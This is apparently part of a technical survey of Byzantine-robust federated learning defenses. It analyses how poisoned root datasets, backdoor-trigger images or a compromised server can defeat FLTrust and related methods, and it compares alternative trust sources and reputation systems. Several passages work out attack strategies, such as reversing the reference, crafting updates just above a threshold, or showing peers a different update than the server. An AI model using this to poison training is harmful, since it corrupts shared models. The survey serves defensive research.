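The third client now determines the update alone. The server rescales (−10, 0) to (−2, 0) and applies it, and the loss rises from 2 to 8. If the attacker reverses the reference in every round and the client keeps sending the same update, the distance from the minimum doubles each time, so the loss is 32 after the second round and 2,048 after the fifth. Adding 99 honest clients would not change this, because they would all score zero.

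An attacker needs control of the server's code to reverse the sign. One who can only replace the root examples has less power. Suppose the replaced examples make (−2, 0) look like the best model. The first reference is again (−2, 0), but after that step the model already fits the false examples, so the reference becomes zero and training stops with a loss of 8.

In either case, the attacker needs at least one client that agrees with the bad reference, since FLTrust otherwise has no update to apply. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which applies FLTrust to fine-tuning an image classifier, has the server apply its own update when all the scores are zero. Under that rule, an attacker who reversed the reference would need no clients.

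BR-DRAG, the root-data defense from *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, is exposed in the same way, since it mixes the reference into each client's update. If $c_i$ is the client's cosine similarity with the reference, the server replaces the rescaled update $\bar g_i$ with

$$(1-\lambda_i)\,\bar g_i + \lambda_i\, g_0, \qquad \lambda_i = \tfrac12(1-c_i)$$

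using the setting from the paper's experiments. An honest update that points away from the reference therefore gets bent toward it. With the reversed reference and only the two honest clients, the model moves to (−1.5, −0.1) and the loss rises to about 6.1. The mixing helps when honest clients are unusual and the reference is good, but it also gives a poisoned root dataset a direct route into the model.

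### A few bad examples in a hundred

An attacker is more likely to corrupt a few root examples than all of them. Let $a$ be the average update that the clean examples would produce, $b$ the average from the poisoned ones, and $p$ the poisoned share. For a single training step, the reference is

$$g_0 = (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

If $b$ were as long as $a$ and pointed the opposite way, this would be $(1-2p)\,a$. The direction would stay correct and the trust scores would not change until half the examples were bad.

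However, $b$ can be much longer than $a$. With the usual classification loss, an example pulls on the model's score for its label in proportion to one minus the probability the model gives that label. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct answer 99% probability on every image. A correctly labeled image then pulls with strength 0.01 and a mislabeled one with strength 0.99. In a set of 100 with one wrong label, the 99 correctly labeled images pull with a combined strength of 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, so the mislabeled one can cancel them all. In general, the two sides balance when the model's confidence in the correct labels reaches $1-p$, so five wrong labels in 100 are enough at 95% confidence.

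This is a worst case, in which all the pulls lie along one line. In a large network the pulls mostly point in different directions, so a wrong example would turn the reference toward itself instead of canceling the rest. The effect still grows as training succeeds. Early on, a bad example counts for about 1% of the reference. Later it may be one of the few examples that the model still fits poorly, and those determine the reference's direction.

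Images with a backdoor trigger in the root dataset could raise the malicious clients' scores above the honest ones. In the edge-case calculation of the previous section, an honest update had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the reference, and one with a hidden backdoor component had 0.45. Suppose the trigger images add the same backdoor component to the reference, half as long as its clean part. The honest clients' similarity drops to 0.45 and the malicious clients' rises to 0.60. If 20 of the 100 clients are malicious, their share of the weight rises from 18% to 25%. When the model is 95% sure of the clean labels, two or three trigger images among the 100 root images could be enough to add a component of this length, because the model hasn't learned the trigger yet and their gradients are nearly full size.

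### What experiments show

Very few published experiments poison the reference of a federated defense. In the most direct one, the BR-DRAG paper corrupted 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10% of the 3,000 images in its root dataset with noise. Accuracy fell as the share rose, but BR-DRAG was always more accurate than FLTrust, and with 5% of its images corrupted it did about as well as FLTrust with clean ones. This is mildly reassuring, but an attacker would replace the noise with labels or triggers that all push the model in the same direction.

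Two related experiments provide less evidence about a compromised reference or server. *FLShield* (2023) includes attacks in which malicious participants corrupt the validation of updates, but its validators are clients, not a server with its own data. In *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning for Communication-Efficient Collaborative Training with Non-IID Private Data* (2020), the clients also learn from a shared unlabeled dataset. Noisy data in that set made the clients' averaged predictions less certain and harmed training, but sharpening the averages reduced the problem.

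Better evidence comes from ordinary training on one machine, where many poisoning defenses also start from a small clean set. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put poisoned examples into the clean sets of five such defenses. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the result of guessing for the first two defenses and the result of using no defense for the others.

| Defense and measure | Poisoned examples | Clean set | Poisoned set | Guessing or no defense |
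|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, poisoned images caught (%) | 1 of 100 | 99.95 | 3.11 | 50 |
| MNTD, skill at spotting backdoored models (AUC, %) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92 | 62.78 | 50 |
| Neural Cleanse, backdoor still works (%) | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83 | 62.67 | 97.4 |
| I-BAU, backdoor still works (%) | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58 | 81.82 | 97.4 |
| MW-Net, accuracy despite wrong training labels (%) | 20 of 100 | 91.18 | 81.84 | 69.99 |

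A single poisoned image made the frequency detector far worse than guessing. Zeng and colleagues' table shows a sharp decline with less than 1% poisoned data only for I-BAU. Two of the other defenses had exactly 1% poisoned examples, Neural Cleanse had 3% and MW-Net had 20%. Zeng and colleagues still summarize the results as a sharp decline with less than 1% poisoned data, and *SAGE* (2026), a later paper on cleaning training data, repeats this claim for all five defenses.

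MW-Net is also the most similar to FLTrust, since it uses the clean set to weight each training example. It was still 12 points better than no defense when a fifth of its clean set had wrong labels, which suggests that weighting can tolerate a fair number of random mistakes. A deliberate attacker could presumably do more harm with the same 20 examples, because the random mistakes didn't all pull in the same direction.

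### Ways in, and the evidence each would leave

A provider that collects root examples from the web has to trust whoever posted them. It can record the source and date of each example so that it can discard everything from a source that later turns out to be bad, though this doesn't prove that any example is clean. It can also collect a second set elsewhere and check whether the two produce similar references. An attacker who planted examples in both places would get past this check.

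The best check on a labeling contractor is a second set of labels from people who haven't seen the first. If the contractor mislabeled 5 of 100 images, relabeling 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of them. Relabeling all 100 takes little more work. The provider can also mix in images whose correct labels it already knows, as long as the contractor can't recognize them.

An insider may know which images are the test items and can change the dataset after the checks. The provider can have reviewers compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, and give it to someone outside the team. A later mismatch would prove that the file had changed, but the hash would not reveal poison that was already there when the reviewers signed off. To catch that poison, the provider needs a reviewer who had no part in collecting the data.

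An attacker who controls the server can backdoor models without the root dataset. *DABS* (2023) describes a malicious server that trains a small network to respond to a trigger and replaces part of the global model with it. In *Sniper Backdoor* (2022), the server backdoors only some of the clients' models. According to the paper, existing defenses that assume a trusted server fail against this attack. It suggests that a trusted third party could run the defense instead.

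Evidence of a tampered server has to come from outside it, because the attacker can falsify its logs. Clients could compare hashes of the models they received, which would reveal a server that sent some of them a different one. An auditor could catch a server that sends everyone the same bad model by recomputing some rounds from the saved updates, the root dataset and the random seeds. With 100 clients, 2,000 rounds and a million four-byte parameters, the updates take up 800 gigabytes, which is affordable to store. But stored updates can reveal the clients' data, so the clients would have to trust the auditor too. And if the root dataset is poisoned, an auditor who uses it would get the same result as the server and find nothing wrong.

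### Finding clean examples

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people can recognize poisoned images. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. Forty-eight professional annotators from three labeling companies then checked one set each, with three people per set. The annotators wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean images. The last column of the table, calculated from these figures, shows what share of the remaining images would still be poisoned after removing everything an annotator flagged.

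| What the attack changes | Poisoned images missed | Poisoned share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Images and labels | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Images only | over 86% | about 9.5% |

People are good at noticing wrong labels, such as a ship labeled as a dog, but they cannot see subtle changes to correctly labeled images, so inspection was nearly useless against this kind of poison. The study used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and people may do better with larger images. Even for wrong labels, one inspector is not enough. If 5 of 100 root examples are mislabeled and an inspector catches each with 91.7% probability, the chance of catching all five is about 65%.

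Automated tools did no better. Five existing methods each chose the 100 images per class that they rated cleanest. Under one attack that altered 10% of the dog pictures, all 100 dog pictures chosen by one method were poisoned.

Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift splits the suspect data in two so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained on clean data should do poorly on manipulated data, so the split with the highest loss should separate them. Under all 12 attacks, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, none of them poisoned, and it did equally well on three parts of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Larger selections are harder. From about 39,000 pictures of traffic signs, it could pick about 4,000 clean ones when the attack had changed only labels, but it stayed precise only up to about 2,000 when the attack had changed only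 images.

*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested a different sifting method for training on top of an existing model. The method selected the most credible 1% of images in each class. In 212 of 225 scenarios, some of which included attacks adapted to the method, all the selected images were clean. In the other 13 (about 6%), at least one was poisoned.

Sifting could give a federated server a root dataset of 1,000 or 2,000 examples from a large pool of web images. But Meta-Sift assumes that the pool contains fewer poisoned examples than clean ones, so the server still relies on an honest-majority assumption, now about images from unknown sources instead of client updates. This may still be worthwhile if the provider finds it easier to gather a mostly clean pool than to keep malicious clients in the minority. *SAGE* replaces the pure set with a few examples that someone has verified and marked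 as clean or poisoned. The defense then depends on those marks being correct, and an inspector who can't see a subtle change will mark the image as clean.

The server could also check its root labels against the shared model by looking for examples that the model gets badly wrong. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) tested this kind of check on clients' data. When few labels were wrong, the check distinguished corrupted from clean data with scores of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on a set of photographed house numbers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As the corruption spread, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.86, probably because the model had begun to learn the wrong labels. Checking the root dataset this way is also circular, because the root dataset helped to shape the model. If malicious clients have taught the model that 7s are 2s, the correctly labeled 7s in the root dataset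 will look mislabeled.

### When most clients score zero

Suppose 80 of 100 clients usually have positive trust scores and one day only 15 do. The server can't tell from the scores whether most clients are malicious or its reference is broken, because reversing the reference has exactly the same effect on the scores as reversing every client's update.

FLTrust follows the 15 clients that still agree with the reference, whether or not the reference is sound. This is the intended behavior when the other 90% of clients are malicious, but if those clients are honest and the reference is wrong, the server discards their updates and gives the attacker's clients all the weight.

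A sudden collapse in client scores across a large federation of verified devices suggests a problem with the reference rather than the clients. An attacker would find it very hard to take over most of a million phones overnight, but one bad file on the server can change every client's score at once. This inference is weaker if anyone can join with emulated phones.

The server can also test whether the reference has changed by rescoring an earlier round. It keeps the model, updates, random seeds and scores from that round, and after the alarm it recalculates the scores with the current root dataset and code. Because the old updates are the same, different scores mean that the reference has changed. If the scores match, the change came from the clients, who may be malicious or may just have new kinds of data. The test fails if the reference was already bad in the earlier round, or if the attacker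 controls the server and fakes the result.

Until the cause is clear, the server can stop training and keep the last good model. This lets a malicious majority halt training whenever it likes, but a model that stops improving does less harm than a corrupted one. Applying the server's own update, as *Federated Art Chase* does when all scores are zero, is the right response to malicious clients but not to a broken reference. Some compromises are also easy to overlook, since a few poisoned root examples may lower all the honest scores only slightly.

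### Is a small dataset easy to protect?

Cao and colleagues answer the concern about poisoned root data by pointing out that the dataset is small enough for the provider's employees to create and label a clean one at little cost. In *Federated Art Chase*, the provider had already trained the model on its own clean images and only had to set aside 1,000 of them.

This works against careless mistakes, and three people can independently label 100 images in an afternoon. But each bad example has more influence in a small set, as in the calculation with one wrong label in 100. A provider that reuses its own training images inherits any poison they already contained. Employees who create the examples are also insiders, one of the two dangers Cao and colleagues name.

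Keeping the root dataset small also conflicts with making it representative, which may take 2,000 examples or more. In the BR-DRAG experiments, automated tools removed outliers and images whose labels looked wrong. An outlier filter may also remove rare clean examples, such as a three-wheeled van or a rare disease, because they can look as odd as poisoned ones. Removing them makes the dataset less representative.

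### Two references

The provider could have two teams collect root datasets from different sources and compare the reference updates. How well this works depends on how noisy the references are. If each is the true update plus a random error of the same length, and the errors are orthogonal to each other and to the true update, two clean references have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If one of them is reversed, the similarity is −0.5, which is easy to notice. But if trigger images have added a backdoor component to one reference, half as long as the true update and orthogonal to the other components, the similarity only drops to 0.47. The server might detect this change by averaging over many rounds, but it would have to know the normal similarity.

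Comparing the two references does not show which one is wrong. A third reference would settle it by majority vote, but this again assumes an honest majority, here among three datasets that the provider chose itself. Alternatively, the server could accept only clients that agree with both references. In the four-client example with references (2, 0) and (−2, 0), no client passes and the server stops. An attacker who corrupts only one reference could then halt training but not steer it. However, honest clients with unusual data would have to pass two tests instead of one.

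All of this assumes that the two datasets are poisoned independently. If each has an independent 1% chance of being poisoned, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each dataset's risk comes from a shared source, such as the same labeling contractor, the chance rises to about 1 in 900. If both sit on a server that an attacker controls, the second adds no protection.

### Layers of trust

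Cao and colleagues also suggest dividing the root dataset into subsets by level of trust and giving the more trusted ones more influence. They leave this to future work, but a simple version is easy to calculate. Suppose the provider's own staff have checked 20 examples and a contractor has labeled 80. If each staff-checked example counts four times as much, the two groups have equal influence. If the contractor mislabeled 32 of its 80, the bad examples would have 20% of the weight instead of 32%. However, the reference would be noisier, about as noisy as one from 64 equally weighted examples. Giving the staff-checked examples even more weight would further reduce the influence of the contractor's errors, but the reference would then depend more on 20 examples that the provider has to trust without further support.

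FoggyTrust, the version that Rassou and Gonzalez built, has layers of servers rather than layers of trust in data, and its ten groups give an attacker ten root datasets to target instead of one. In their tests, it lost its advantage over FLTrust when malicious clients relabeled their Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. They explain that updates trained on wrong labels are plausible and consistent with one another, and that a group of 10 clients leaves less room for error than a group of 100 when a malicious client gets a high score.

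## Other sources of a trusted reference

Most of the defenses so far require the server's operator to supply clean data. A keyboard company can do that, but the operator of a hospital federation may have no scans. Researchers have tried to get the reference from a trusted client, from samples that clients keep, from a data generator and even from the updates themselves. Each option replaces the assumption that the server's data is clean with an assumption about someone or something else.

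### A trusted client

Lavond, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)*, use a trusted client to estimate how much honest training changes the model. In each round, their method, TAG, works as follows:

1. The trusted client trains the shared model on clean data, as the other clients do on their own data.
2. The server runs the old shared model and every client's new model on the clean data and records the score that each model gives to each class.
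3. For each client and class, it measures how far the scores have moved from those of the old model. The measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is always between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the trusted client's largest distance by a constant and uses the result as a threshold. A smoothing step keeps the threshold steady, since otherwise a malicious client could slip through in a lucky round.
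5. It drops every client whose largest distance is above the threshold and combines the rest.

If the trusted client's largest distance is 0.12 and the constant is 2, the threshold is 0.24. A client that trains a backdoor tends to shift the scores of the backdoor's target class, and a distance of 0.45 for that class would exclude the client.

The justification for the constant 2 assumes that an honest client's distance for each class is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a limit for that class. The client's largest distance is then, on average, at least half the highest of these limits, so doubling it is enough on average to reach that limit. Lavond and colleagues admit that the distances may not be spread so evenly. The constant also means that if the trusted client's own distance is above 0.5, the threshold is above 1 and the server cannot exclude anyone.

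The experiments on TAG used three sets of photographs and ten clients per round, of which one, two or four were malicious. The same malicious clients took part in every round from the start. TAG stopped the backdoors in every case with little loss of accuracy. The median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust failed at every attack strength, though FLTrust at best delayed the backdoor.

FLTrust did much better against the backdoors of 2021, which relied on enlarged updates. Lavond and colleagues explain that a backdoor client mostly trains on the ordinary task, so its update can point in much the same direction as an honest client's even though its model gives different outputs. They also concede that two quite different models can produce similar outputs, in which case a rule that compares updates might catch a client that TAG misses.

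TAG's trusted client is a model trained on a small clean dataset, which somebody still has to supply. The method changes how the server uses the data more than where the data comes from. In a federation of hospitals, one that the others trust could act as the trusted client, but it would have to run the other members' models on its own scans or send the scans to the server. The others would also have to assume that its training is typical. If its data is unusually easy for the shared model, its model hardly changes, the threshold is low, and TAG may exclude honest hospitals with harder cases.

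### Samples that outsiders can check

Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022), in *CELEST*, built a federated system in which organizations jointly train a model to detect malicious web traffic. Its defense against poisoning, DTrust, relies on the clients to raise the alarm. Each participating client keeps a small trust dataset, such as records of traffic to a server that is known to control malware. When a new shared model arrives, the client tests it on this dataset and compares the loss with the lowest loss of any earlier model:

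$$\text{loss impact} = \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\min}}$$

If the loss impact is above a threshold, the client sends the server its trust dataset and the number of the round with the best model. The server then investigates:

1. It checks the samples with outside tools such as VirusTotal, a service that reports whether security companies consider a file or web address malicious.
2. It confirms that the earlier model did well on the samples and the current one does much worse.
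3. It recomputes the last round's model without each client in turn and measures how much the loss falls.
4. If leaving out a client lowers the loss by more than a threshold, it removes that client, undoes its update and tells the client so that it can investigate.

In the tests, 30 clients trained for a day, with a round every half hour. Ongun and colleagues made the clients by dividing up two universities' networks, so they did not represent 30 separate organizations. Five malicious clients tried to teach the model that one kind of attack was harmless, and five others had correctly labeled examples of that attack. The score below combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect.

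| Attack the malicious clients tried to hide | No poisoning | Poisoned, no defense | Poisoned, with DTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Takeover of home routers | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Exploit of a web framework | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

DTrust found the poisoning within four rounds, or two hours. It reacts only after the model gets worse, so clients use a poisoned detector in the meantime. Limiting the size of updates, a common defense, did not prevent the collapse.

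DTrust replaces clean data at the server with an honest client that has seen the attack and an outside tool that recognizes it. The server does not have to believe the client that complains, because it can check the evidence. This advantage over the other sources depends on the field, since security companies publish verdicts on web addresses but nobody does the same for hospital scans or text messages. Even in security, the tools have gaps. When Ongun and colleagues checked the 100 most suspicious records from each of the two universities, 24 of the 200 had an unknown status. An attacker would probably most like to hide a new attack that no tool recognizes.

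The leave-one-out test in step 3 can also underestimate the harm done by clients that act together. Suppose 25 honest clients send +1 for some parameter and five malicious ones send −20. The average is −2.5, and without one of the malicious clients it is still −1.9. If the loss grows with the square of the distance from +1, removing that client lowers it by only about a third. If the threshold is too high, all five stay.

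### Client samples in a secure enclave

A single reference mostly reflects the majority of clients. DiverseFL, the method from *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, avoids this by giving each client its own reference. Before training, every client sends a small representative sample of its data to a secure enclave on the server. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its data hidden from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it. In each round, the enclave trains on each participating client's sample to produce a guiding update, and flags the client as faulty if the client's own update differs too much from it.

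A client with rare data no longer looks odd, because the enclave compares each client only with itself. In experiments, DiverseFL was nearly as accurate as a server that knew which clients were faulty and left them out. The method is designed for clients that become faulty during training, such as a phone that joins with good data and is infected with malware a month later.

A client that is malicious from the beginning can choose its own reference. If it labels its 7s as 2s in both the sample and its training data, its update agrees with the guiding update and passes the enclave's check. The defense therefore assumes that each client was honest when it handed over its sample, and that the hardware protects the sample afterwards. The enclave can prove to clients which program it is running, but not that another client's labels are correct. The operator's staff can't relabel the samples either,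 because the enclave hides the data from them. Samples can also go out of date as clients' data changes, and replacing them lets a client that has since turned malicious send a bad one.

### Synthetic reference data

A server with a few real examples can generate more. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, do this with tables of personal records. Their server holds 1% of the training data and generates another 4%, so four fifths of its reference data is synthetic. The generator, called a Gaussian copula, works in four steps:

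1. It replaces each value with its rank in its column, so an income higher than 90% of the others becomes 0.9.
2. It converts the rank to the matching point on a bell curve, here 1.28.
3. It measures how strongly each pair of columns varies together on this scale.
4. It draws random rows with the same pairwise relationships and converts them back, so that 1.28 becomes the income at the 90th percentile of the real rows.

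The server trains a reference model on these data and computes a cosine similarity for each client, with negative values set to zero as in FLTrust. It also measures how unequally the client's model treats two groups, such as men and women. The trust score is

$$\text{Trust}_n = \text{Dev}_n \cdot e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}_n}$$

where $\text{Dev}_n$ is the similarity, $\text{Fair}_n$ is the gap between the groups in the share of true positives the model finds, and $\tau$ sets how much the gap matters. The server averages the updates whose score is above a threshold.

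Li and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and Adult, a dataset for predicting income. In each round, 20 of 100 clients took part and 20% were malicious. The table gives results for the setting they call most challenging, in which clients have different data, some attackers falsify the group recorded in their data, and the others send harmful updates. The gap is the same measure as $\text{Fair}_n$, so lower is better.

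| Rule | COMPAS accuracy (%) | COMPAS gap | Adult accuracy (%) | Adult gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.32 | 0.258 | 82.09 | 0.018 |
| FLTrust | 63.17 | 0.217 | 81.74 | 0.220 |
| GuardFed | 65.83 | 0.055 | 82.58 | 0.015 |

GuardFed treats the groups much more equally than FLTrust, but its accuracy is only slightly higher. On Adult, the median does almost as well without reference data. GuardFed's accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points as the malicious share rose from zero to half. Accuracy and fairness improved as the server's dataset grew from the 1% of real data to 10%, though most of the fairness gain came by 4%. A comparison with 5% of real data would show how much the synthetic rows contribute.

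The generator can't add information that the real rows lack. For a dataset of 6,000 records, the real 1% is 60 rows. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population has a 55% chance of being missing from 60 random rows, and the synthetic rows would then lack it too. The generator also reproduces only relationships between pairs of columns. Suppose the correct label is "yes" exactly when two yes-or-no answers agree, and each answer is "yes" half of the time. Neither answer alone predicts the label, so the generator assigns labels independently of both answers. Half of the synthetic rows, or 40% of the whole reference dataset, would have the wrong label. Real data is rarely this extreme, but synthetic labels still need checking.

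GuardFed also has a weakness unrelated to synthetic data: it doesn't rescale the updates it accepts. In the earlier example with four clients, the update (28, 96) has a similarity of 0.28 with the reference. If the threshold were 0.2 and the fairness term made no difference, the server would average this update with the two honest ones, and the loss would rise from 2 to about 549. With the same updates, FLTrust lowered the loss to 0.31. A threshold of 0.3 would exclude the update, but an attacker that knows the threshold can craft one with a similarity just above it.

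Li and colleagues suggest that other generators, such as language models, could produce non-tabular reference data. An image generator trained on a huge public collection might supply examples of groups missing from the server's small sample. The server would then also have to trust whoever trained the generator, and a generator trained on little data about a rare disease would produce unreliable scans of it. GuardFed itself still requires the real 1% to be clean.

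### Synthetic updates instead of a reference

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) proposes FoundationFL, a method that needs no reference data. After the clients' updates arrive, the server generates synthetic updates and combines all the updates using an existing rule such as the median or the trimmed mean. The synthetic updates are meant to make these rules harder to manipulate.

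This can help when most clients are honest, but it cannot replace a trust anchor because the server's only information about the task still comes from the clients. In the earlier pair of federations with relabeled digits, the server would generate the same synthetic updates and end up with the same model whichever side is honest.

If 60 malicious clients send −1 for a parameter and 40 honest clients send +1, the median is −1. When the server adds 50 copies of the median, the share of −1 values rises from 60 of 100 to 110 of 150. The method therefore still depends on the assumption that most clients are honest.

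### Keeping data off the server

Mouri and colleagues object that the server should not store client data. This objection doesn't apply to a root dataset made by the provider's own staff. It applies better to the experiments, since the main FLTrust tests drew their root examples from the clients' pooled data, and GuardFed's server starts with 1% of the training data. It also applies to DTrust, whose clients send samples to the server when they raise an alarm, though an organization may not mind sharing malware records.

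Cao and colleagues give the example of Google employees typing root data on Gboard, the company's Android keyboard, and cite for it Google's announcement of federated learning (McMahan and Ramage, 2017, in *Federated Learning*). The announcement mentions neither employees typing for this purpose nor a reference dataset. It describes a test on query suggestions, in which the phone records whether the user clicked on a suggestion, and mentions better language models only as something Google hopes for.

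*Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) reports that Google later used federated learning for next-word prediction in Gboard. The claim about employees may still be true, since companies often test products on their staff, but the cited page doesn't support it. The example is therefore not evidence that a root dataset protects any deployed system.

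If a company asked its staff to type text, they would probably leave out much of what they would write to a friend, knowing that their employer would read it.

McMahan and Ramage also describe tasks that don't need federated learning, such as recognizing dog breeds, which depends on carefully labeled examples, and filtering spam in Gmail, where the data is already in the cloud. A provider could easily make a root dataset for these same tasks. Most of the 2021 tests of FLTrust used pictures of digits, clothes and common objects, which are closer to dog photos than to private messages.

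A more serious privacy conflict is that FLTrust needs the direction of each client's update, which Secure Aggregation hides. McMahan and Ramage describe this cryptographic protocol, which lets the server decrypt only the average update, and only if hundreds or thousands of users have taken part. For example, the average is zero whether two clients send (2, 0) and (−2, 0) or both send (0, 0). With a reference of (2, 0), FLTrust would accept (2, 0) and reject (−2, 0), but it can't identify either update from the average.

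TAG and GuardFed need individual models or updates too. Ongun and colleagues acknowledge that under privacy-preserving aggregation, DTrust could only go back to an earlier model and could not identify the malicious clients. An enclave could resolve the conflict by scoring the updates internally and releasing only the weighted average. DiverseFL uses its enclave to both check and combine the updates. Clients then have to trust the hardware maker instead of the server operator.

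### Comparing the sources

| Source of the reference | Who must be trusted | How to check | What it covers badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data made by the provider's staff | The staff who create and label it | Independent relabeling | People and situations unlike the staff |
| Trusted client (TAG) | The client and whoever supplied its clean data | Independent relabeling, and a second trusted client for comparison | Honest clients whose models change more than its own, and attacks that barely change outputs on clean data |
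| Trust datasets held by clients (DTrust) | An honest client that has seen the attack, and the outside tools | Comparing the verdicts of several tools | New attacks, and fields without such tools |
| Client samples in an enclave (DiverseFL) | Each client when it joins, and the hardware maker | Proof of which program the enclave runs, but not of correct labels | Clients that are malicious from the start, and data that changes later |
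| Synthetic data (GuardFed) | Whoever supplied the real examples, and the generator | Relabeling the real examples and a sample of the synthetic ones | Groups missing from the real examples, and patterns that involve more than two columns |
| Synthetic updates, no reference (FoundationFL) | Most of the clients | Verifying devices, which does little against malware | Honest clients with unusual data, and any malicious majority |

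## Reputation carried across rounds

FLTrust computes new trust scores in every round and discards the old ones. A reputation system keeps past scores, so it can detect attacks too small to notice in any single round.

Suppose honest updates vary around the right value of some parameter with a standard deviation of 1, and a malicious client adds 0.3 to its update every round. In one round, 0.3 is too small to distinguish from the normal variation. Over 100 rounds, the malicious additions total 30, while an honest client's random deviations mostly cancel and typically total about 10 in either direction. Over 400 rounds, the malicious additions total 120 and the honest deviations about 20.

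In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that if an aggregation rule ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds, attackers can keep the model's error above a certain level. This holds even when all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. In their remedy, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one, so the server doesn't need a reputation score. Averaging reduces the noise in honest updates, which makes malicious updates harder to hide.

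An honest hospital with unusual scans may push a parameter by 0.3 in every round, just as an attacker might. After 100 rounds, their totals would be the same. Summing each client's updates across rounds averages out random noise, but it doesn't separate unusual clients from malicious ones.

### Four early systems

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, in which the server adds up each client's past updates and lowers the weight of clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction. It does this assuming that updates from fake clients run by one attacker resemble each other more than updates from honest clients do. *CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li, 2021) combines a similar comparison with a reputation for each client that rises or falls over time. In *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), the server predicts each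 client's next update from earlier rounds and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the predictions.

None of these three methods uses data held by the server. In ByGARS, the server uses its own data to build a reputation for each worker.

FoolsGold gave little protection against a backdoor in a more recent test. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the clients malicious. The backdoor worked on 83 to 94% of the test images, depending on how much data the attackers poisoned, compared with 86 to 98% without any defense.

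### How newer systems keep score

The simplest reputation is a moving average. If $s_t$ is a client's score in round $t$ and $\gamma$ is the memory, the reputation is

$$r_{t+1} = \gamma\, r_t + (1-\gamma)\, s_t$$

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026) uses this formula with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the newest round counts for 10% and the influence of any round halves about every seven rounds. The framework is for operators of power grids and similar systems that jointly train a detector of network attacks. A client's round score is the cosine similarity between its update and the trimmed mean of all updates. The server halves the score if the update's length is more than three times the median length or less than a tenth of it. The server then multiplies each client's weight in the average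 by that client's reputation.

This design conflicts with its own secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates that the server has to score.

In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (FPP; Assumpcao and Villas, 2025), the server judges each round as a whole. Before each round, some clients test the current model on their own data and report the loss. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server restores the approved model and multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in the bad round by 0.85. After a good round, it multiplies their reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Clients with a higher reputation are more likely to join the next group of testers, from which the server picks the clients that train.

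Syros and colleagues use penalties instead. In each round, their server splits the updates into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. A suspect client's penalty goes up by $p$, and any other client's goes down by $r$, but not below zero. Only clients with no penalty contribute to the model, and the server can permanently ban clients whose penalty grows too large.

The penalties are meant for rounds in which chance gives the attackers a majority, so that the smaller cluster is the honest one. With 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, and 20 chosen per round, counting the possible selections gives a malicious majority in about 10% of rounds and a tie in another 12%. Syros and colleagues estimate that a malicious majority occurs in about a third of rounds, which is too high. Their formula gives a larger value as the server samples more clients, although the risk shrinks.

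Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, combine three scores for each client:

- how well its update agrees in direction with the average of its own past updates
- how far its update lies from the mean of all updates in the round
- how regularly it takes part and how steady its response times are.

The weights of the three scores change with the stage of training and the kind of attack the server suspects. Every client starts with a reputation of 0.5, gains 0.05 after a round in which it looks benign, and loses 0.15 after one in which it looks suspicious. The server excludes clients whose reputation falls below half of a threshold that also changes during training. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients sending noise, the gains and losses raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1%. The printed algorithm can't exactly match the one used in the experiments, because it recomputes reputation from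 the three scores in every round, which would erase the gains and losses of any client chosen again.

Clients can also rate each other. Seidi, Roy and Das (2025), in *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare*, do this with medical centers that jointly predict how long patients will survive. If $R_{ik}$ is center $i$'s opinion of center $k$, it changes in each round as follows:

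$$R_{ik} \leftarrow R_{ik} + \alpha \sum_j R_{ij}\, m_{jk}$$

Here $m_{jk}$ is the improvement in prediction that center $j$ measures when it adds $k$'s update to its own model, and $\alpha$ sets how fast reputations change. Center $i$ therefore gives the most weight to measurements from the peers it already trusts.

This works only if most of the trusted raters are honest. A malicious center can also evade the ratings more simply. To protect patient privacy, each center adds noise to the update it shows its peers and sends the original to the server. The two copies are supposed to differ, so the malicious center can show its peers a good update and send the server a bad one.

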